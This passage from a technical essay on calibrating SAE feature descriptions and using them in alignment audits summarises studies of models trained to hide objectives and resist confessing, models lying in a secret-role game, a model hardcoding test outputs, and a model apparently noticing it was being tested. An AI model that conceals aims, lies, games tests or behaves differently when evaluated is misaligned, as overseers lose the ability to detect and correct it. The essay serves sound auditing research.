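Step-by-step reasoning can make the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites work in which methods that treat inconsistency as a sign of error did worse than chance on mistakes that a model makes repeatedly. Choosing a temperature can correct an explainer's average confidence, but it does not show which features have misleading evidence. Finding those features requires different evidence or a direct check.

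### From a secret word to an open description

The secret-word results transfer only partly to feature descriptions. The oracles read activations at ten positions from a model with one strong secret, while a self-description explainer receives a single feature's direction. Descriptions are also harder to grade than single words, because a vague one may be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) put 77 questions about reasoning transcripts to an oracle, and a language-model judge rated 49.4% of its answers vague or generic. Repeated samples could all give a vague description such as "text about organisations", and the resulting confidence could look well calibrated under a lenient test.

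Measuring sampling agreement also requires a way to decide when two descriptions match. If an explainer writes "competition between companies" in nine of 20 samples, "rivalry among firms" in nine and "football results" in two, its agreement is 45% by exact wording and 90% by meaning.

Forced choice could work for features if researchers pooled every explainer's descriptions into one list and had each explainer score them all. They would have to merge paraphrases first, or the two wordings of business competition would split the probability. A harder problem is that the scores always add up to 100%, even if every candidate is wrong. The list of 20 secret words always contained the answer, but a list of feature descriptions might not, so it needs the option "none of these". Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp call the case with neither candidates nor labels the hardest and the most important for auditing,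 because an auditor looking for a hidden objective does not know in advance what it is.

The study therefore gives good reason to ignore a self-description explainer's written confidence and to score candidates instead. ECE for feature descriptions has to be measured on features with checked descriptions, so the study's ECE values are not estimates of it.

### Recalibrating with an anchor set

Researchers could correct an aggregation model's probabilities as follows:

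1. Draw anchors at random from the features in the catalogue. If few descriptions have middling probabilities, draw at random within each range of probability, and weight each range by its share of the catalogue.
2. Check the descriptions with the trusted procedure, using reviewers who have not seen the votes or the probabilities.
3. In each range, compare the average stated probability with the share of descriptions that are right.
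4. Fit a rescaling, such as temperature scaling, to all the anchors.
5. Repeat the comparison on another random sample that played no part in the fitting.

Suppose 40 anchors have stated probabilities above 95%, averaging 97%, and 30 of them are right. The observed rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 86%. If 95% of such descriptions were right, a result this bad would occur less than once in 10,000 trials. The model is clearly overconfident, but it is much less clear whether the corrected probability should be 65% or 85%.

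Temperature scaling would turn 97% into 75% with a T of about 3.2. The same T turns 99% into 81% and 60% into 53%. The last correction could be wrong, since these 40 anchors contain no information about descriptions with a stated probability of 60%, so the fit should use anchors from every range of stated probability.

Rescaling also cannot separate descriptions that have almost the same stated probability. In the earlier example with two dependent explainers, answers with a stated probability of 99.8% were right 91% of the time, and those with 99.5% were right 39% of the time. Treating everything above 95% as one group would give them all a probability of 72%, which is right on average but too low for the first set and too high for the second. If there are enough anchors, researchers should compare probabilities with outcomes separately for each common pattern of votes.

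The second sample in step 5 should match how the catalogue will be used. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp fitted their rescaling of confidence scores on either a random half of the samples or ten of the 20 secret words, then tested it on the rest. Platt scaling, a common method, reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B's written number to 0.009 on the random split. The number still contained almost no information, so the rescaled score was in effect a constant guess. On new words, its ECE was 0.22. Rescaling the agreement score reduced its ECE from 0.07 to 0.02 on a random half, but increased it from 0.06 to 0.09 on new words. On Qwen3.6-27B, however, the same correction reduced ECE on new words from 0.15 to 0.01.

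New words were harder because accuracy varied widely from word to word. Qwen3-8B's oracle found "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12%. The 6,000 samples covered only 20 words. Similarly, 100 test passages for each of 40 features provide only 40 anchors. A correction fitted on one layer or SAE needs to be rechecked before researchers use it on another.

ECE is unreliable when samples are small. With 40 anchors in a bin and a true rate of 75%, chance alone produces an average gap of about 5 percentage points between the observed and true rates, so even a perfectly calibrated method would appear miscalibrated. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* notes that ECE falls as data points are added, even if the method's calibration doesn't change. Two catalogues' ECE values are therefore comparable only if they come from similar numbers of anchors.

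### Sets of descriptions and abstention

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) gives the standard rule. Each of n anchors gets a score that is high when the right answer looked unlikely, such as 1 minus that answer's stated probability. The scores are sorted from lowest to highest. To cover the right answer at least 90% of the time, the cutoff is the score in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up to a whole number. A new feature's set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

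With 39 anchors, the threshold is the 36th lowest score. If it is 0.85, the set contains every answer with a stated probability of at least 15%. For example, if a feature's candidates have probabilities of 60% for "competition between companies", 25% for "conflict between groups", 5% for "football results" and 10% for "none of these", the set contains the first two.

The guarantee holds even if Dawid–Skene's assumptions are false, but a poor model will produce large sets. It also has conditions of its own:

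- The anchors and the new features must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with random draws from one pool. Anchors from layer 5 give no guarantee for layer 20.
- The 90% is an average. Coverage could be 98% for easy features and 82% for hard ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) describes a variant with separate thresholds for each label, and researchers could do the same for each layer if they had enough anchors. The average also runs over possible anchor sets, and with only 39 anchors, the coverage from any one set could easily be 5 points higher or lower.
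- Researchers must not discard anchors that the explainers got wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* warns that filtering in this way invalidates the guarantee.
- The right answer must be available to choose. If the explainers propose a right description for only 80% of features, no set of their descriptions can reach 90% coverage. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, point out the same limit for methods that sample candidate answers. Including "none of these" as an answer avoids this, but a set that contains it tells the reader little.

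Many users want one description, or a clear statement that the catalogue has no reliable one. To serve them, a system must be able to abstain, and it needs a different guarantee. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes ensuring that a set contains the right answer from controlling the error rate among the answers a system keeps. Even if 90% of all sets contain the right description, fewer than 90% of the single-description sets may be right. For example, if half the features had large sets that always contained the right description, and the other half each had a single description that was right 80% of the time, overall coverage would still be 90%.

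Xu and colleagues choose a confidence threshold below which to abstain and derive a lower bound on accuracy above it. Suppose 140 of 200 anchors are right, and a threshold keeps 100 anchors, including 91 of the right ones. Accuracy rises from 70% to 91%, and the bound is about 90%. But the derivation treats the 70% as exact, when a sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the guarantee is weaker than it looks. The guarantee again requires exchangeability. In this example, abstaining would also remove 49 right descriptions from the catalogue, along with 51 wrong ones.

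### An entry for the business-and-war feature

A finished entry would give separate probabilities for the trigger and the effect. The "right" candidate is the most specific one that passes the stated test, and "none of these" means that no candidate passes, so the probabilities in each group add up to 100%. The numbers below are invented.

For the trigger, all the explainers that voted chose "competition between companies", and the aggregation model gave it 97%. Among the 40 anchors in the earlier example, which had the same pattern of votes, the majority's description was right for 30, a rival candidate for four, and no candidate for six. For the effect, the votes split two to one in favour of "war", as on the earlier ballot. Among 25 anchors with that pattern, the majority was right for 17, the dissenting explainer was right for three, and neither was right for five.

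| Question | Answer | Probability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What activates the feature? | Competition between companies | 75% | 60–86% |
| | Conflict between groups | 10% | 4–23% |
| | None of these | 15% | 7–29% |
| What does amplifying it promote? | Words about war | 68% | 48–83% |
| | Words about business competition | 12% | 4–30% |
| | None of these | 20% | 9–39% |

The entry should also name the model, layer and SAE, state the tests that define "right", and give the date and source of the anchors. Without the tests, a reader could not tell whether 75% refers to ordinary web text or to sentences a language model wrote from the description.

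Multiplying the two main probabilities gives a 51% chance that both descriptions are right, but this assumes that their errors are independent. They may not be, because a feature that is hard to describe on one side may also be hard to describe on the other. The two probabilities alone allow anything from 43% to 68%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' combined claim, about war in business and social settings, would also need its own probability.

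A direct test of the feature can update a description's probability. Suppose correct trigger descriptions pass a certain test 90% of the time and wrong ones pass 30% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds by three, which raises the probability of "competition between companies" from 75% to 90%. A failure divides the odds by seven, which lowers it from 75% to 30%. These updates are valid only if the test does not tend to miss the same errors as the explainers.

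## What should an audit conclude from uncertain descriptions?

A catalogue entry gives probabilities for one feature, but an auditor has to reach a conclusion about a whole model. An audit here means an investigation into whether a model has aims or habits that its developers did not intend, such as quietly favouring one country's interests. Feature descriptions can give auditors useful leads, although in experiments so far they have usually added less than careful questioning of the model. They also produce many false alarms, because only a tiny share of the features are relevant.

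### From a description to a hidden aim

Auditors can search a catalogue for a worrying concept, such as "deception", and look for texts that activate the matching features. They can also run the model on chosen prompts and read the descriptions of the most active features. *Section 4b*, an online digest of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a large-scale search of the first kind. An automated pipeline picked out SAE features for concepts such as reward hacking and deception, flagged training transcripts in which those features reached the 99th percentile of activation, then grouped the transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour. A 99th-percentile cutoff flags about 1% of cases even when nothing is wrong, so the result depends heavily on the filtering.

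Even if a feature's description is right, its activity may not show that the model has a hidden aim. A "deception" feature may be active because the prompt contains a story about a con artist. It may also stay inactive while the model lies, because the lie contains no words about lying. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put 38 models in a game where lying about their secret role helped them win, and every model lied at least once. They checked several features of a Gemma model with descriptions such as "deception and betrayal", and most were inactive during most of the lies. The study is small and preliminary, with 2 to 30 trials per model. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the descriptions may be inaccurate, but the descriptions could also be accurate for texts that discuss deception and not apply to the act of deceiving.

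Descriptions can also cause false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that when an ordinary Llama model took capability tests, its most active feature had a description about refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing.

### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden aim and challenged four teams of people to find it. The researchers first trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, the models that grade answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases while concealing its aim of exploiting the reward models' known errors. Three of the teams found the hidden aim, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report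 in *AuditBench* (2026).

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that researchers could repeat the game. According to a summary by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agent could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the documents about the fictional study. The second SAE probably had no clear feature for the central idea, and better descriptions of its other features could not have supplied one. The successful SAE may have worked mainly as a search engine for incriminating training data.

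Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then repeated the audit with an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), both trained only on general text. To win, the auditing agent had to show that the model had learned that its odd habits were documented reward-model biases. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the model's training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

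The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the test. Its descriptions covered individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, which the agent could discover by asking for a recipe. They did not mention the idea that connected the habits. NLA descriptions sometimes mentioned it, but the test favoured them. The researchers had extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, and had chosen a layer where earlier work on the same model had found information about reward-model bias. An NLA trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

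### AuditBench

One model with one hidden aim is a narrow test. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

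With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools raised this to 51.6–58.0%. All three used a second language model to generate many varied prompts, and none examined the internals of the model under audit. SAE descriptions helped little for any type of model. Tools that read or altered activations raised success by about 7 points on average for the easiest models to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 points for models with the stronger training against confessing.

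Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a case where SAE descriptions clearly helped. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with SAE descriptions as well. Descriptions about AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed the bias. Even here, two of the prompt-generating tools did better, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

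An agent can also fail to use a correct description. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers needed to pass the tests. The SAE descriptions mentioned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

These success rates resemble sensitivity, the share of real cases that a test detects. They don't measure false accusations, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) also included harmless models. A person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs, which had no training in concealment, and flagged neither of the two harmless models. This result is encouraging,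 but with only two harmless models, the true rate of false accusations could be as high as 78% at 95% confidence.

### What do the tools add to the transcript?

Planted behaviours may make interpretability tools look better than they are. Narrow training can leave traces of the planted topic in a model's activations, so an auditor can simply look for concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore studied behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were called "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30.

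The researchers ran many such experiments, then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict from a transcript whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. In some conditions, it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA, or descriptions of the 15 most active SAE features at each token it selected. None of these tools improved its predictions. The result held for two target models and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

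The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The NLA explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The experiment was limited because most behaviours were simple and the researchers did not allow interventions, which could have revealed the answer directly. It is therefore evidence against inferring causes from active features, but not against using intervention explainers.

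*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, tested oracles on safety tasks that they could not solve by reconstructing the nearby text. In one task, Qwen3-32B changed its answer to match the user's opinion without mentioning that opinion in its reasoning. The oracle distinguished these transcripts from unaffected ones with an AUROC of 0.60, not much better than guessing, but the test used only 20 prompts.

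In another task, Qwen worked on problems that were either complete or missing a key fact. The researchers selected 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", and gave the oracle Qwen's activations on each phrase in both situations. The oracle gave the same answer for both in 53 of the 54 cases. It reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing.

The oracles did better at choosing among plausible options and at detecting that someone had subtly altered the model's activations. Their answers also seemed well informed about topics that Chinese models censor, but on some prompts the oracles gave more information when they received no activations, so the information more likely came from their own training. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the study, recommends repeating every test without activations.

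Comparing the audited model with an ordinary one is another useful control. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), SAE descriptions from a model with a secret helped an auditor find the secret, while information from the original model did not help and sometimes misled the auditor. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* compared the concealing and confessing answers of a model trained to deceive. Forty-three features differed significantly even after a strict correction for multiple tests, but some of the differences reflected language patterns that existed before the deceptive training. A significant difference in activation therefore does not show that a feature represents concealment.

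### A search through 16,384 features

Suppose an auditor searches an SAE for features that are active on text about deceiving users, and that 16 of its 16,384 features really are. An explainer votes yes or no on each feature. Its sensitivity is 80%, so it votes yes on 80% of the relevant features, and its specificity is 99%, so it votes no on 99% of the others. The expected numbers of hits are

- true hits: 16 × 0.80 = 12.8
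- false hits: 16,368 × 0.01 = 163.7

Only 12.8 of about 176 hits, or 7%, are relevant, although the explainer is right about nearly 99% of all features.

Requiring a second explainer to agree can help a great deal if the two make different mistakes. The explainers in the table have the same sensitivity and specificity, and their misses are independent.

| What counts as a hit | True hits | False hits | Share of hits that are relevant |
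|---|---|---|---|
| One explainer votes yes | 13 | 164 | 7% |
| Both vote yes, independent false alarms | 10 | 1.6 | 86% |
| Both vote yes, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 10 | 82 | 11% |
| Either votes yes, independent false alarms | 15 | 326 | 5% |

If the two explainers' false alarms are independent, the second removes 99% of the first's false hits. But if it repeats half of them, most of the remaining hits are still wrong. Repeating half corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.5, which is not an extreme assumption. Even at 0.39, the average in Kohli's panel of language-model judges, only about 14% of the remaining hits would be relevant.

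Requiring two explainers to agree also lowers sensitivity from 80% to 64%, and it makes sense only if both describe the same aspect of a feature. Auditors should therefore search triggers and effects separately, as with the two ballots, and use at least two explainers for each.

### How many relevant features are there?

An auditor may also want to know how many relevant features the SAE contains, including those the search missed. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. The Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects the number of positive results for both kinds of error. For features, it becomes

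estimated number = (hits − all features × (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The search above produced 176.5 hits on average. With a specificity of 99%, we would expect 163.8 hits even if no feature were relevant. The difference is 12.7, and dividing it by 0.79 gives about 16, the correct number. But the estimate is very sensitive to small changes in specificity:

| Assumed specificity | Estimated relevant features |
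|---|---|
| 98.9% | Below zero |
| 99.0% | 16 |
| 99.1% | 37 |
| 99.2% | 57 |

Each extra tenth of a percentage point of assumed specificity adds about 20 features to the estimate. Sensitivity matters much less. With specificity at 99%, lowering the assumed sensitivity from 80% to 60% raises the estimate only from 16 to 21 features.

No anchor set of practical size can measure specificity this precisely. If an explainer wrongly votes yes on two of 250 irrelevant anchors, its estimated specificity is 99.2%, with a 95% interval of about 97.1% to 99.8%. The same hits would then be consistent with zero to about 180 relevant features.

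It would be better to check the hits themselves. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 176 would take about 29 hours and would show that 13 are relevant. The auditor could then divide 13 by the sensitivity of 80% to estimate a total of about 16. An error in sensitivity would still matter, since a value of 60% would give about 22, but the estimate would no longer depend on a tenth of a percentage point in specificity.

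The same correction matters when auditors report how often a model seems to have a certain thought. Anthropic reports that on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, NLA descriptions suggested Claude knew it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated 4% as a rough false-alarm rate, because the same method flagged two of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work. If the method detected every real case, the corrected figure would be (26 − 4)/(100 − 4), or 23%. If it detected only half, the figure would be 48%. Nobody knows what share it detects, because no one can directly observe what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using such percentages only to compare conditions.

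Correction cannot fix a test that gives positive results equally often whether or not the thing it tests for is present. In the experiment with missing facts, the oracle's sensitivity and specificity added up to about 1. This makes the denominator of the correction formula close to zero, so the number of positive answers cannot be used to estimate how many problems were incomplete.

### When the search finds nothing

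If reviewers check every hit and none is relevant, how reassuring that is depends on the search's sensitivity. Sensitivity is harder to measure than specificity because only about one feature in 1,000 is relevant, so a random anchor set of 250 features would contain no relevant ones about 78% of the time. Researchers could plant relevant features or collect ones that other methods had found, but both may be easier to detect than the features an auditor is worried about.

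Having 16 relevant features offers less protection than the number suggests, because an explainer's misses may not be independent. If they were, it would almost never miss all 16. But Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles were bad at finding the particular word their target model kept secret, and an explainer that is similarly bad at recognizing deception could miss all 16 features.

An SAE may also have no feature for the concept, as seems to have happened in the auditing game. Even a complete search of one SAE covers only the layer it was trained on. And a model's objective may depend on how several features interact, with no single feature representing it.

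An auditor can use Bayes' rule to work out how much these doubts matter. Suppose the auditor starts with a 30% probability that a model has a hidden aim, and reviewers never confirm a false hit.

| Chance that the search would find a real aim | Probability of the aim after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 80% | 8% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 10% | 28% |

The middle row would apply if the SAE had only a 50% chance of containing a suitable feature and the search had an 80% chance of finding it if it did. In the last row, the search barely changes the auditor's belief. An auditor who does not know which row applies should not treat a search with no hits as strong evidence of safety.

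### What an audit report should state

Barez and colleagues warn that interpretability can create false confidence when understanding is partial or incorrect, and they cite recent arguments that interpretability claims should be falsifiable and reproducible. For feature descriptions, this means giving readers enough information to recalculate the result under different assumptions. The table shows what a report could include, using invented results for the search described above.

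| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and coverage | Which features are active on text about deceiving users? One SAE at one layer, with 16,384 features |
| Explainers | Two observational explainers that use different language models |
| Shared components | Both read the same activating examples, and one scorer tested both sets of descriptions |
| Anchor set | 250 irrelevant features drawn at random and 20 planted relevant ones, checked by reviewers who had not seen the votes |
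| Error rates for the first explainer | Sensitivity 80% (95% interval 58–92%) and specificity 99.2% (97.1–99.8%) |
| Joint errors | How often both explainers were wrong about the same anchor |
| Results | 176 hits from the first explainer, of which reviewers confirmed 13 |
| Comparison | What an auditor found by questioning the model, without any descriptions |

Joint errors need their own entry because an audit can't tell the 86% case from the 11% case using individual error rates alone. In this example, the explainers share activating examples, which is a good reason to expect a figure closer to 11%. The anchors may not be enough to show which case applies, since each explainer would produce only two or three false alarms on 250 irrelevant features.

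The comparison with questioning matters because most published case studies lack one. In a blog post about their experiment, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues note that most case studies in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, do not show what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone. They suggest separating what was visible in the transcript from what only the tool revealed. They also advise treating causal claims based on these tools as no more than suggestive.

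Auditors should then recalculate each conclusion with the error rates at both ends of their intervals, and with different amounts of shared error. "At least 13 features are active on text about deceiving users" stays true under all of these changes, because reviewers checked those features directly. "The SAE contains about 16 such features" becomes a range of about 14 to 22 when sensitivity varies across its interval, and this range assumes that planted features are as hard to find as natural ones. "The model intends to deceive its users" does not follow from any of these numbers. The features could be active because the model detects deception in its input, so supporting this claim would require evidence from the model's behaviour or from experiments that change the features.

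In the AuditBench case about AI regulation, the agent got the idea of asking about AI policy from the descriptions and based its conclusion on the model's answers. If the descriptions had been wrong, the agent would have wasted some questions, but it would not have had to withdraw its conclusion.

If the search had found nothing, the report should say that the search detected 16 of 20 planted features and that reviewers did not confirm any relevant feature in this SAE. It should not conclude that the model has no hidden aim.
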